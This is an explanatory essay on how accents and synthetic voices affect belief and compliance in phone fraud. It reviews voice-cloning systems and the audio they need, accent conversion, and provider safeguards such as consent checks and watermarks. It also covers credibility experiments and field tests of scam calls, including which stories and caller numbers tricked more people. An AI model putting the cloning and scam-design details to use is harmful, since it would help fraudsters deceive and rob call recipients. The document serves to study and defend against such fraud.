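# Accent, trust and synthetic voices: predicting persuasion and fraud, and choosing safeguards

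## Accents, synthetic voices and phone fraud: the terms and the question

Voice phishing is fraud by phone call or voice message in which a caller poses as someone the target would trust and asks for money or private information. The caller may be a person with a script or a synthetic voice, meaning speech that software produces or transforms. Synthetic voices can now imitate particular people and take on many regional and foreign accents. Psychologists, linguists and marketing researchers have run experiments on how a speaker's voice and accent affect what listeners believe, agree to and notice. Those experiments might help to predict which fraudulent calls will work and which safeguards are worth having.

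Someone in Dundee answers the phone to a caller with a Dundee accent, who reports a problem at the bank and asks them to move their savings. The voice may be software. The practical questions are whether the accent makes the listener more likely to move the money, and whether the provider, the company whose service produced the voice, could have done anything about it. Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University in Dundee, told the news site DIGIT that a Southern British English accent might make him suspect a scam, while a local-sounding caller might pass for someone from his own bank branch. That is a plausible guess from one listener. Testing it requires specifying what "local" means, what kind of software made the voice and which reaction to measure.

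### Accent, dialect and the word "familiar"

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language that shows where, or in what group, the speaker learned it. A dialect also has its own words and grammar, and a linguistics text from Indiana University describes accent as the pronunciation that goes with a dialect. Some Americans from the South pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike, which is a feature of their accent, while a Scot who says "aye" for "yes" is using a dialect word. Synthetic speech can combine the accent of one dialect with the words of another, because the words come from the script and the accent comes from the voice. For example, a scammer can use a voice with a Dundee accent to read a script written like a bank letter.

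Everyone has an accent. UMass' *Dialects and Accents* (2021), a set of teaching slides, lists "I don't have an accent" as a common false claim. People who say this often speak the standard accent, the one their society treats as neutral or prestigious, such as General American in the United States. The standard accent owes its privileged position to education and socioeconomic power (Henderson, *Everyone Has an Accent*, 2018).

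For many American listeners, their own accent is also the standard one, General American. If Americans in an experiment trust it over a foreign accent, the result can't show whether they prefer it because it is their own or because it is prestigious. Testing listeners in Dundee would separate these explanations, since their own accent is not the standard one.

"Familiar" is more ambiguous, because researchers and journalists use it in at least three senses. It can mean an accent the listener has often heard, even if they don't share it. For example, a Dundonian may have heard Southern British English on television every day for forty years. It can also mean the listener's own accent. Finally, it can mean the voice of a known person, such as a daughter or a manager, which the listener recognises as that individual's. A stranger's local accent suggests that the speaker belongs to the listener's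 group, but a known voice identifies a particular person, which gives the listener a much stronger reason to respond.

Even careful researchers mix these senses. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing scholar whose team found that people are more easily persuaded by voices resembling their own, attributed the effect to "familiarity" in an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026). Her team measured resemblance in timbre, the quality that makes two voices at the same pitch sound different. Two people can share an accent and have quite different timbres.

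### How software makes or changes a voice

Text-to-speech software turns written words into spoken ones. In Qwen3-TTS, a system from the Chinese company Alibaba, a model predicts a string of small sound units from the text, and a decoder turns the units into audio. Voice cloning also uses a recording of a particular person to produce a voice clone, a synthetic voice made to sound like that person. According to *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), the recording shows who is speaking, and the text should determine how the speech is delivered.

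*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways to clone a voice from a recording. The software can convert the recording into a list of numbers that characterises the speaker, then use that list to generate new speech. Or the user can supply the recording with its transcript, and the model continues in the same voice. Neither method requires retraining the model. Speech can start about a tenth of a second after the text arrives, which is fast enough for a live conversation.

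Developers now measure the recording needed to clone a voice in seconds. The Qwen team gives a figure of 3 seconds, *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) gives 3 to 10 for modern systems generally, and Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) gives 5 to 60. ElevenLabs accepts 10 seconds for an "instant" clone but recommends one to two minutes (*Voice cloning*). For a "professional" clone, which involves training a model on the one speaker, it asks for at least half an hour.

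These amounts are enough to produce a clone, but a convincing one may take more. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played annotators a real recording of someone talking in a meeting and a clone speaking the same words, and asked which was real. The annotators picked the Qwen3-TTS clone in 27% of rounds with the transcript method and 36% with the list-of-numbers method. They picked clones from three other open systems in at most 9%. These rates are rough because there were only three annotators. The recordings used to make the clones averaged 84 words, which is closer to half a minute of speech than three seconds. With very short clips, when the transcript had only three words and one was wrong, the researchers' check flagged 65% of the clones for signs of repeated, skipped or invented words.

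The annotators said clones lacked breathing and background sounds and kept too steady a pace. A phone line probably hides some of these flaws. Poor source recordings are also becoming less of an obstacle. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) covers cloning from noisy, echoing and unclear speech. On the noisy and echoing clips, its model kept much more of the speaker's identity, by an automatic measure, than a version of ElevenLabs' system with noise removal.

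Voice cloning still has trouble with accents. ElevenLabs warns that instant clones may not reproduce uncommon accents well, because they depend on the model's training data, and that users can't change a clone's accent afterwards. A clone of someone with a strong local accent could therefore sound like them but have the wrong accent.

Accent conversion starts from live or recorded speech instead of text. The software changes the pronunciation but keeps the words and, as far as it can, the speaker's voice. *AccentCanvas* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that converts foreign-accented English to American-accented English and the reverse. It extracts the content of the speech, predicts new sound units for the accent the user requests, and produces them in the original speaker's voice. Twenty professional listeners rated how closely the output matched the target accent, giving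 it 3.3 out of 5 for conversion to American and 3.4 for conversion to foreign accents. In an automatic comparison, the output was closest to the requested accent in 84% of cases when that accent was American, but in only 13% when it was foreign. Removing an accent seems to be much easier than adding a specific one, which is what a scammer who wants to sound local would usually need to do.

That model is meant for dubbing, but others work live. *PHONOS* (2026) describes one that neutralises foreign accents with a delay of at most 241 milliseconds, to hide where speakers come from. Call centres already pay for the technology. In 2026 Krisp announced live accent conversion to British English so that agents in India or the Philippines would "sound local", and claimed a 26% rise in sales conversion. Companies' own figures deserve caution. Language Log's *A new voice morphing application* reports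 an unsuccessful search for a credible outside evaluation of a similar product, made by the start-up Sanas and adopted by the call-centre operator Teleperformance.

### Who the caller pretends to be

Triantafyllopoulos, Spiesberger and colleagues (2025) survey research on voice phishing in *Vishing*. In the usual scripts they describe, the caller poses as the IT department asking for a password, the police, or a relative who urgently needs money. They argue that live calls suit fraudsters because the caller can adapt to each answer and the victim has no time to step back and think.

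Sorting calls by whether the target could know the speaker helps predict what a voice adds. A stranger who poses as a bank, the police or a government office has no particular voice to match, so any believable one will do. Accent could plausibly matter in these calls. Abertay University's *Study shows that AI can convincingly mimic regional dialects* raises the worry that scammers could choose a dialect to match the area they are calling.

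A scam that claims a relative is in distress needs to imitate a voice the victim knows, though perhaps only briefly. Nautilus recounts the case of Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian mother who took a call from a man who said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played a short recording of the daughter's cloned voice, sounding panicked, and did the rest of the talking himself. Del Mastro wired $5,400, and learned the truth only when her daughter failed to turn up at the agreed place and then answered her phone at work.

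The manager at work falls somewhere between the two. Nautilus' *Is That Really Your Boss on the Phone* describes a bank manager in Hong Kong who began a $35 million transfer because he thought the company's director had requested it for a merger, which did not exist. An employee who talks to the director every week will compare the voice with memory, but one who has never heard the director speak is in much the same position as someone taking a call from a stranger.

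The safeguards a provider could have used differ between the calls. Before cloning a voice, it can run a consent check, which is meant to confirm that the voice's owner has agreed. Microsoft, for example, requires approval for access and a recorded statement from the speaker. A consent check is directly relevant to the kidnapping call, but it does much less about the Dundee bank call, where the scammer can use a stock voice that imitates nobody or an accent converter on their own speech. For that call, the provider would have to limit which accents it offers or add a watermark, an inaudible signal in synthetic speech that software can recognise later. All of these safeguards depend on the scammer using the model through a provider. Qwen3-TTS is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run beyond its maker's control.

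### What researchers measure

Some experiments on voices measure credibility, meaning how true or trustworthy listeners rate a statement or a speaker. Others measure compliance, meaning whether listeners do what a caller asks or say they would. Still others ask listeners whether a speaker is lying, or whether a voice belongs to a human or a machine. Synthetic voices have made credibility easier to study because a researcher can now change the accent while keeping the words the same (Liu et al., 2026).

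Trusting a voice, recognising that it is synthetic and paying a fraudster are separate outcomes, and a result on one is weak evidence about the others. Someone can rate a caller as trustworthy and still ring the bank before paying. Someone else can recognise a synthetic voice at once and pay anyway, since legitimate businesses use automated callers too. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note that spotting an artificial caller is only a first step towards deciding whether the call is fraud. Recognising synthetic voices also doesn't help against a human fraudster with a real local accent. Queen Mary University of London's *AI-generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices* summarises a study in which listeners had difficulty telling voice clones from people and rated some AI voices as more trustworthy than human ones. These results don't show whether the listeners would have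 sent a caller money.

Attention also differs between experiments and real calls. Participants asked to judge voices are paying attention to them, but someone who gets a call from "the bank" while cooking dinner may not be. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues draw on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people either weigh the content of a message or, when distracted or uninterested, rely on shortcuts such as how credible the speaker seems. An accent could therefore affect a distracted person more than laboratory results suggest, or the person might not notice it.

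### Telling voices apart, and leaning towards "human"

The annotators in the meeting-speech test knew that exactly one clip in each pair was fake. A person on the phone hears only one voice, has no reason to expect a fake and will probably assume the voice is human. A listener's answer therefore depends on two things, which signal detection theory measures separately. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the listener tells two kinds of voice apart, and response bias (c) is how much the listener leans towards one answer regardless of the evidence.

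Take an invented experiment. Listeners label voices "human" or "AI", then receive a warning about AI voices, then label some more.

| | Human voices called "human" | AI voices called "human" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 65% | 0.46 | −0.61 |
| After the warning | 65% | 48% | 0.44 | −0.17 |

A z-score is a percentage's position on a standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842). The measure d′ is the z-score for human voices minus the z-score for AI voices. Before the warning, d′ is 0.842 − 0.385, or about 0.46. A d′ of zero would mean that the listeners can't tell the voices apart. The measure c is the average of the two z-scores with the sign flipped, which gives −0.61. With "human" as the answer of interest, a negative c means a lean towards saying "human", and zero means no lean.

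The warning made listeners warier but no better at telling AI voices from human ones. The share of AI voices that passed for human fell from 65% to 48%, which would look like success on its own, but the share of human voices they accepted fell by nearly as much. As a result, d′ hardly moved, while c went most of the way to zero. If listeners had still accepted 80% of the human voices, d′ would have risen to 0.89. Kirk found that real listeners also became warier without getting better at telling the voices apart, according to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*.

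Wariness can still be useful, but its drawbacks depend on how common synthetic callers are. If 100 of every 1,000 calls come from software, then on the invented figures the warning leads listeners to suspect 17 more of those 100 and 135 more of the 900 human callers. That may be acceptable if suspicious listeners only hang up and ring the bank's published number, but it may not be if they ignore a real call from a hospital.

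## Whether an accent makes a statement more believable

A bank impostor usually opens with a claim the listener can't check, such as "someone in Leeds is trying to use your card". The scam can't proceed unless the listener finds the claim at least plausible. Since 2010, psychologists and linguists have tested whether a speaker's accent changes how true a statement sounds. Most of their studies compared native and foreign accents, and most used trivia, so listeners lost nothing by misjudging a statement.

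### "Ants don't sleep"

Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, played Americans 45 trivia statements that few people know to be true or false, such as "Ants don't sleep". The recordings came from three native English speakers, three non-native speakers with mild accents (Polish, Turkish and Austrian-German) and three with heavy accents (Korean, Turkish and Italian). Each listener heard 15 statements in each kind of voice and rated each statement by marking a 14 cm line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The score was the distance of the mark from the false end.

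To rule out prejudice against the speakers, the researchers made it obvious that the speakers were only reading aloud. Each participant first recorded five statements, supposedly for later participants, and learned only afterwards whether the statements were true. Participants who had just read out statements they knew nothing about had good reason to ignore the next reader's background.

Listeners still believed statements more when they heard them in a native accent. On a 14 cm line, the average rating was 7.59 cm for a native accent, 6.95 cm for a mild foreign accent and 6.84 cm for a heavy one. The gaps of 0.64 and 0.75 cm between the native and foreign accents are about 5% of the line. Listeners were close to guessing throughout, as all three averages were near the 7 cm midpoint, and a foreign accent moved the average from just above it to just below. The experiment had only thirty listeners,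 and the researchers excluded two of them for guessing its purpose.

Lev-Ari and Keysar attributed the gap to processing fluency, which is how easily a listener understands a message. Foreign-accented speech takes more effort to follow. Listeners don't notice that the effort comes from the accent, and they take it as a sign that the statement is doubtful. People may learn this habit because true statements get repeated more than false ones, and repetition makes a statement easier to take in. In earlier studies of printed statements, people judged "Woes unite foes" more accurate than "Woes unite enemies", and believed a statement more when the colour of the type made it easier to read.

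If listeners mistake the effort of understanding an accent for a sign that a statement is false, telling them about the mistake should help them correct it. In a second experiment, the researchers told 27 new listeners that the study was about whether people are less likely to believe speakers who are hard to understand, and asked them to rate how hard each speaker was to follow. This time mildly accented statements averaged 7.52 cm, about the same as the native speakers' 7.47, but heavily accented ones still averaged only 6.90. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because the second also grouped the statements by speaker.

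If effort causes disbelief, listeners in the first experiment should have believed statements in heavy accents clearly less than those in mild ones, but they didn't. Lev-Ari and Keysar suggested that listeners may have noticed the heavy accents and partly corrected for them. This is possible, but they had no direct evidence for it.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, tried to extend the finding but failed three times to reproduce it. They reasoned that if the effort of understanding speech makes statements sound false, noise should too, so they mixed a native speaker's statements with hiss, and later with a babble of other voices. Separate listeners confirmed that louder noise made the speech harder to follow, but truth ratings hardly changed. The tests were small, with 26 listeners for the hiss and 12 and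 then 13 for the babble, and the hiss test included no noise-free recordings.

Souza and Markman then had 65 students rate trivia read by a native speaker, a Brazilian and a Korean, and found no reliable difference. The accents were noticeable, but they hadn't checked whether these recordings were hard to understand. For their third study they did check, and other listeners rated the foreign speakers much harder to follow than the native speakers (3.5 against 1.05 on a seven-point scale). In that study, 60 students read a product's specifications, heard a customer review of it and estimated its price. Good reviews raised the estimates a lot, so the students were listening, but the reviewer's accent made no detectable difference. This study is the closest of the three to a phone call, because the students had to act on what the speaker told them. Souza and Markman concluded that the 2010 result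 might have been a false positive.

Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl (2017), in *Credibility of native and non-native speakers of English revisited*, found more mixed results. They used nearly the same statements with 121 students in Prague and Łódź, none of them native English speakers. Overall, the students believed native speakers more. British speakers scored highest, but Americans did not score reliably higher than Czechs. Czech speakers also scored about the same as the French, Arabic and Russian speakers, so sharing an accent did not obviously make speakers more believable to the Czech students.

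The strongest support for fluency comes from *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers* (Grabka and Lev-Ari, 2021), which describes an attempt to make an accent easier to understand. In the experiment, 220 native speakers of British English heard eight short stories read by either British or Polish speakers, then rated 50 trivia statements, half in each accent. People who had heard the British stories rated British-accented statements at about 60 out of 100 and Polish-accented ones at 38. Among people who had heard the Polish stories, the gap was 14 points instead of 22. They also transcribed Polish-accented sentences more accurately, and in the statistical analysis this better comprehension accounted for 90% of the stories' effect.

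About a third of the narrowing came from lower ratings for the British speakers, and better understanding of Polish accents doesn't explain that drop. The comprehension test also reused recordings that the Polish-story group had already heard, so memory may explain part of their advantage.

Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, repeated the study with the original recordings. They registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't choose an analysis after seeing the results. Among 216 listeners in England, the average ratings for all four combinations of story and statement accent fell between 53.2 and 54.8. Neither the accent nor the practice had any effect. The result held when they rescaled each person's ratings, and when they left out 27 people who were slow, knew some Polish or had mainly non-British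 social circles.

These listeners understood Polish accents well from the start. Those who had heard only the British stories wrote down about 50 of 60 key words correctly, against 36 in the original study. Barlow and colleagues point out that if listeners have no difficulty understanding an accent, the fluency explanation predicts no gap in belief. That's fair, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation. But the only close repeat still did not find the 22-point gap, and nobody knows why the two groups differed so much in comprehension. The original researchers recruited through contacts, mailing lists and social media, while the later team used a paid online panel. FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt simply as failed.

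In *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024) had 60 Italians listen to 40 statements, do five minutes of arithmetic, then rate the truth of those 40 statements and 40 new ones. Half heard only native speakers, and half heard only foreigners with strong accents. Repetition, which is known to make statements easier to process, raised ratings by about 0.6 on a six-point scale. Accent made little difference, with new statements averaging 3.58 from native speakers and 3.50 from foreigners. Repetition raised ratings about equally for both groups of speakers. A caller may therefore gain more belief by repeating a false statement than by changing accent.

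### Reading an accent study

The studies disagree partly because they represent accents and ask about them in different ways. The table converts each gap to a share of the rating scale.

| Study | Listeners | Speakers | Check on understanding | How much more listeners believed native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, first experiment | 28 | 3 native, 6 foreign | Four judges rated difficulty | 5% of the scale |
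| Souza and Markman, trivia with accents | 65 | 1 native, 4 foreign | None for these recordings | No reliable gap |
| Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl | 121 | 6 native, 6 foreign | Listeners marked what they missed | Reliable gap overall, but none between Americans and Czechs |
| Grabka and Lev-Ari | 220 | 6 British, 8 Polish | Writing down sentences | 22%, or 14% after practice |
| Barlow and colleagues | 216 | The same recordings | Writing down sentences | Under 2%, not reliable |
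| Lorenzoni and colleagues, new statements | 60 | 20 native, 20 foreign | Listeners rated clarity | Under 2%, not reliable |

The number of speakers matters because voices differ in many ways besides accent. If one person represents "native English", a listener who likes that person's voice will seem to like the accent. Pace can differ too. In the Italian study, the foreign speakers averaged 4.2 seconds per sentence and the native speakers 3.3. An earlier Italian study, summarised by Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl, found that pause length and pitch range affected credibility more than the strength of a Chinese accent did.

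A study should also check whether listeners found the accent hard to understand, ideally by having them write down what they heard. Without that check, a null result could mean either that the effort of understanding an accent doesn't affect belief or that this accent took no extra effort to understand. Even a good check can mislead if it uses different people from the main experiment. In the Italian study, a separate group who heard one sentence from each speaker found the foreign speakers less clear, but the main listeners, who had heard four sentences from each, reported no reliable difference.

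In five of the six studies in the table, each listener heard both native and foreign voices, which invites comparison. A phone call is more like the Italian design, since the listener hears one caller. This is a reason to favour the small estimates for phone calls.

Finally, participants lose nothing if they misjudge a giraffe's need for water. Someone deciding whether to move their savings has more reason to think carefully but may also be more frightened, and trivia ratings can't show which effect matters more.

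### Hard to follow, or from the wrong group

The main alternative to the fluency explanation is stereotyping. On this view, listeners recognize from an accent that the speaker belongs to a different group, which brings to mind their beliefs about that group, including how far to trust its members.

If listeners doubt accented speakers because their speech takes effort to understand, a clear accent shouldn't make a speaker less believable, even if listeners dislike the speaker's group. Noise or a thick accent should, even if the accent is from an admired country, and practice in listening should reduce the doubt. If stereotypes are the cause, a clear accent can still make a speaker less believable, noise on a native speaker's voice shouldn't matter, and some accents should make people believe the speaker more.

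Neither explanation accounts well for the trivia results. Noise didn't lower belief, and practice reduced the accent penalty in one study but not in its replication. Stereotypes didn't predict belief either. Lorenzoni and colleagues had 109 other people rate the speakers on eleven traits. The foreigners scored lower on eight, including honesty and trustworthiness, but adding the trait scores didn't improve the prediction of which statements listeners believed. Barlow's team found that participants who agreed with more stereotypes about Polish migrants gave lower truth ratings to all speakers, including British ones. In a Swiss study by Ladina Stocker, French-speaking and German-speaking participants associated credibility mostly with their own group's accent but rated statements the same whoever read them. Wetzel and Gygax (2021) also found no penalty for foreign accents among French-speaking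 participants.

Stereotypes may matter more when the speaker vouches for the message. *The influence of accent on the evaluation of trust-building efforts during conflict* reports how native Hebrew speakers responded to a recorded peace proposal from a Palestinian delegate. They judged him less competent and less warm when he had a heavy Arabic accent than when he had no detectable one, and thought the proposal less favourable to them. Listeners knew he was Palestinian in both versions, so his identity alone can't explain the difference. Part of it could have come from the extra effort of following a heavy accent. A scam caller is closer to the delegate than to someone reading trivia, because the caller claims to know about the listener's account and wants something.

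People may also believe a statement more because the speaker is foreign. In an earlier experiment by Lorenzoni's group, participants read trivia that the researchers attributed to either a native or a foreign speaker, and they believed the foreign speaker's statements more. One suggestion is that people assume foreigners know things they themselves don't. This could offset any loss of belief caused by the effort of understanding an accent, and explain why so many studies find no effect. It probably wouldn't help a caller who claims to be from the listener's own bank.

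Child speakers provide another test because their pronunciation also differs from the adult norm. *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility* (2024) reports that German listeners believed trivia from German children more than similar trivia from German adults. Goodwill towards the children seems a more likely explanation than ease of listening, although the researchers couldn't be sure how hard the children were to follow.

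### Regional accents

A scammer with a synthetic voice is more likely to choose between a local accent and the national standard than between a native accent and a foreign one. The title of a magazine article by Lev-Ari, *Why people trust accents that match their own, even when they shouldn’t*, suggests that local listeners should trust the local accent more. But the Polish-accent study compared British voices with Polish ones, so it didn't test a local accent against the standard one.

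Pooled results on accents come mostly from hiring. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, found that people see candidates with standard accents as more hireable. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* describes a separate analysis of job interviews, in which candidates with non-standard speech did no better when the interviewer also had non-standard speech. Both analyses cover ratings of job candidates rather than belief in statements, and the interviewer and candidate may have had different non-standard accents. Still, the results give little reason to assume that people automatically favour speakers who share their accent.

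Ratings of truthfulness show the opposite pattern. A 2018 study by Frances and colleagues, cited in the German paper on child speakers, found that Spanish listeners believed statements more when the regional accent was stronger. In *Lost in Pronunciation* (Kuyucu, 2025), 137 Turkish adults listened to personal anecdotes in standard and non-standard accents, and in a standard accent with poor sound to test the effect of fluency. They rated the non-standard speakers less competent but more truthful, and Kuyucu concluded from the analysis that these speakers seemed more truthful because they seemed warmer. Personal anecdotes are well suited to conveying warmth, but whether listeners believe a claim about a frozen bank account may depend more on how competent the speaker seems.

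When money is involved, listeners trust a standard accent more. In a game described in *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust* (Torre, White and colleagues, 2023), players decided how much to invest with a simulated partner. They trusted a partner with a non-regional standard accent more, even as evidence built up about how the partner actually behaved. Slower speech also raised trust. *Familiarity Determines Whether Accent Affects Attitudes and Behaviors of the Listener* reports a similar result from China, where participants in simulated hiring and investment trusted speakers with a Henan accent less than speakers of mainstream Mandarin. The difference disappeared when the speaker was an acquaintance, so findings about strangers' accents shouldn't be applied to a cloned voice of someone the listener knows.

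### Accented voices made by software

All of these experiments used the accents of human speakers. Liu, Bradshaw and Chodroff, in *AI-ccent judgements*, tested whether listeners apply the same stereotypes to voices they know are synthetic. They made 16 voices with ElevenLabs' software, four in each accent: Yorkshire, standard southern British, General American and Southern American. Twenty British and twenty American listeners rated the voices from 1 to 6. Yorkshire voices scored highest for trustworthiness and standard southern British voices highest for professionalism, much like the split between warmth and competence in Turkey.

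Half of those listeners were American, so the Yorkshire result is unlikely to reflect a preference for one's own accent. There were only four voices per accent, so the result could partly reflect which voices the software happened to produce. The listeners also rated the voices and were not asked whether they believed what the voices said. A Dundee accent might do as well as a Yorkshire one, with Scottish Standard English in the professional role, but that is a guess based on a different British region.

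*Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (Ravi, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) studied accents in conversation rather than in isolated clips. Groups of three teachers worked on a shipwreck survival exercise with an AI agent called Phoenix, which had the same instructions whether it spoke with a British, Indian or African American accent. In a survey afterwards, the teachers' ratings of its competence, manners and personality didn't differ reliably by accent.

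Their drawings of Phoenix did differ. Nine of the ten teachers with the British voice drew a machine, while 12 of the 17 with the Indian or African American voice drew a person. In the recorded sessions that the researchers analysed closely, the group with the Indian-accented voice came to treat the agent as a colleague and took its advice. The group with the African American voice stopped trusting the agent after it repeatedly got their list wrong. These differences are hard to attribute to accent because each accent had only one voice, a different researcher ran the sessions for each accent, and a technical fault left two groups with no voice. The study's 33 participants were also too few to rule out small effects in the survey.

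Listeners attach social meaning to synthetic accents, so a forecaster can reasonably assume that a good synthetic accent has about the same effect as the human accent it imitates. If listeners follow the accent easily, the best starting assumption is that it doesn't change how true a statement sounds. For a foreign accent that takes effort to follow, a fair allowance is a loss of up to 5 points on a 100-point scale. The estimate should leave out the 22-point gap, because the same recordings produced no gap the second time.

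A local accent may make a statement either more or less believable than the national standard accent would. The ratings mostly suggest a difference of a few points at most, in either direction. Warmth ratings favour the local accent, while investment games favour the standard one. The investment games are probably the better guide to the caller in Dundee who wants someone to move their savings, because moving savings is a decision about money. Neither kind of study measures how likely the listener is to pay, though field tests of scam calls come closer.

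## Whether an accent makes people do what a stranger on the phone asks

In March 2017, researchers at Arizona State University used an autodialler to call the office phones of 3,000 of the university's staff and faculty and try to get personal information from them. The people called did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers varied the caller's number, story, voice and accent, and counted how many people complied (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019, *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*).

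### Three thousand scam calls

The researchers first studied more than 150 real scams to see what callers did, then randomly split the staff into ten groups of 300. Each group got a different version of the call, though some versions differed only in the number or name on the phone's screen. The caller claimed to be either from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, or from the "W-2 Administration", an invented university payroll office named after a tax form. The IRS callers usually threatened a lawsuit. Anyone who pressed 1 to continue was asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which identity thieves can use. To protect people, the system recorded that someone had pressed a digit but not which one. A recording of a researcher then explained the experiment and asked whether the scam had convinced them, and why.

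Some people may have typed made-up digits, so the researchers excluded everyone who entered digits but said afterwards that the scam hadn't convinced them. They called the remaining 111 people who entered digits, 3.7% of everyone on the list, "possibly tricked".

Two groups heard the lawsuit threat in a recorded human voice, one with an American accent and one with an Indian accent, which the researchers chose because it came up in reports of real scams. The American accent possibly tricked 6 people out of 300 and the Indian accent 3. The 3 is probably a mistake, because one table in the paper lists six unconvinced people in the Indian-accent group and another lists five, and the paper's totals add up only with five, which would make the number possibly tricked 4. Even with 6 against 3, a gap at least that wide would appear about 31% of the time if accent made no difference. After a correction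 for testing seven features at once, the p-value was 0.63, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The gap also depends on subtracting the people who said the scam hadn't convinced them. Before that subtraction, the Indian accent was slightly ahead, with 13 people pressing 1 and 9 entering digits, against 9 and 8 for the American accent. The order flipped because there were five such people in the Indian-accent group and two in the American-accent group. They said they weren't convinced moments after learning that they had given digits to a fake scammer, so some may have been saving face.

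The caller's claimed identity made a far bigger difference. The tax-office calls possibly tricked 3 people out of 600, and the payroll calls 39 out of 600. That comparison slightly favors the payroll scam, because its calls displayed a local number and the tax calls a Washington one. When both scams used a local number and a synthetic male voice, the tax scam's lawsuit threat possibly tricked 6 people out of 300, and the payroll scam's threat to withhold pay possibly tricked 21 out of 300, three and a half times as many. Staff who explained why they had doubted the tax calls mostly said that the IRS doesn't make calls like that.

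### What six cases against four can show

The table compares accent with the other features the researchers tested. Each ratio shows how many times as many people the first version possibly tricked as the second, and the range after it is the 95% confidence interval. The accent row uses the corrected count of 4.

| Change to the call | Possibly tricked | Ratio (95% interval) | Significant after correction |
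|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll office instead of tax office | 39 v 3, of 600 each | 13 (4 to 42) | Yes |
| Toll-free number instead of Washington number | 12 v 2, of 300 each | 6 (1.4 to 27) | Yes |
| Female instead of male synthetic voice | 10 v 2, of 300 each | 5 (1.1 to 23) | No |
| Human instead of synthetic voice | 6 v 2, of 300 each | 3 (0.6 to 15) | No |
| American instead of Indian accent | 6 v 4, of 300 each | 1.5 (0.4 to 5.3) | No |
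| Office name on the phone's screen instead of none | 31 v 21, of 300 each | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.5) | No |
| Threat instead of reward | 23 v 19, of 600 each | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.2) | No |

On these counts, an American accent could have more than halved the scam's success rate, made no difference or multiplied the rate by five. Tu and colleagues rightly say that they can't conclude whether accent matters. They also describe the effect as very small, which is easy to misread because their measure of size reflects the gap in percentage points, and that gap was bound to be small when hardly anyone fell for the tax scam. If a scammer rang a million people, a success rate of 2% instead of 1% would mean 10,000 more victims.

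The experiment was too small to detect even that difference reliably. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 2%, this comes to about 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or roughly 2,300 people per group. With 300 per group, the chance of detecting a doubling was only about 17%. If the true rates were the ones observed, 4 and 6 in 300, it would take about 5,800 people per group to show it.

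A more effective scam would have been a better test of accent. The office-name row has the same ratio as the accent row but a much narrower interval, because the researchers tested it with the payroll story, which possibly tricked more people. If they had also used that story to test accent, 300 people per group would have been just enough to detect a doubling from 7% to 14%.

Voicemail also shrank the experiment, since most of the calls never reached a person. *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, by Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, dealt with this by ringing people up to five more times over the next five working days. It also used live callers, who can put more pressure on a listener than a recording can. The 186 participants were volunteers from a university, mostly students. They knew that a fake scam would come within three months, but a large fraction still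 gave away information. The 27 scripts varied the caller's story, the form of persuasion and the information requested, but not the accent.

The Arizona experiment had other problems. Within five hours, the journalism school had emailed its staff a warning and the telephone office was blocking some calls. Complaints later stopped the experiment for about 12 hours. These interruptions probably didn't favour one accent over the other, because the system dialled all ten groups in random order. The experiment also used only one speaker for each accent, which is a more serious problem for the accent comparison. The comparison between human and synthetic voices is out of date because speech software has improved so much since 2017.

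### A survey with synthetic scammers

*Exploring the Impact of Ethnicity on Susceptibility to Voice Phishing* (Ray, Saha and colleagues, 2023) compared US English with the accent of each listener's first language. The researchers recruited 140 paid participants online through Prolific. All were fluent in English, and 35 each had English, Hindi, Spanish or Chinese as their first language. The researchers used Murf.AI, a commercial voice generator, to make two scam messages in English. One said that a parcel with a prize was waiting and asked for card details to cover shipping, and the other asked for card details to issue a new card for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Everyone whose first language wasn't English heard one message in US English and one in the accent of their first language, then said how likely they would be to hand over the details.

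Spanish and Chinese speakers were more willing to share their details when the voice had a US accent, by 23.7% and 8.7% respectively. Hindi speakers were more willing when it had a Hindi accent, by 11.2%. In their open answers, most people who were willing to share said it was because of the message's urgency.

There are several reasons to put little weight on these percentages:

- The results come from a short conference poster, which doesn't make clear what the percentages are percentages of.
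- The poster uses polychoric correlation, a statistic meant for ordered categories such as "unlikely" to "likely", but native language and accent have no natural order.
- The participants were filling in a survey about an audio clip and had no card details at stake. Their average age was 33 and the oldest was 62, so few would have been expecting a Medicare card.
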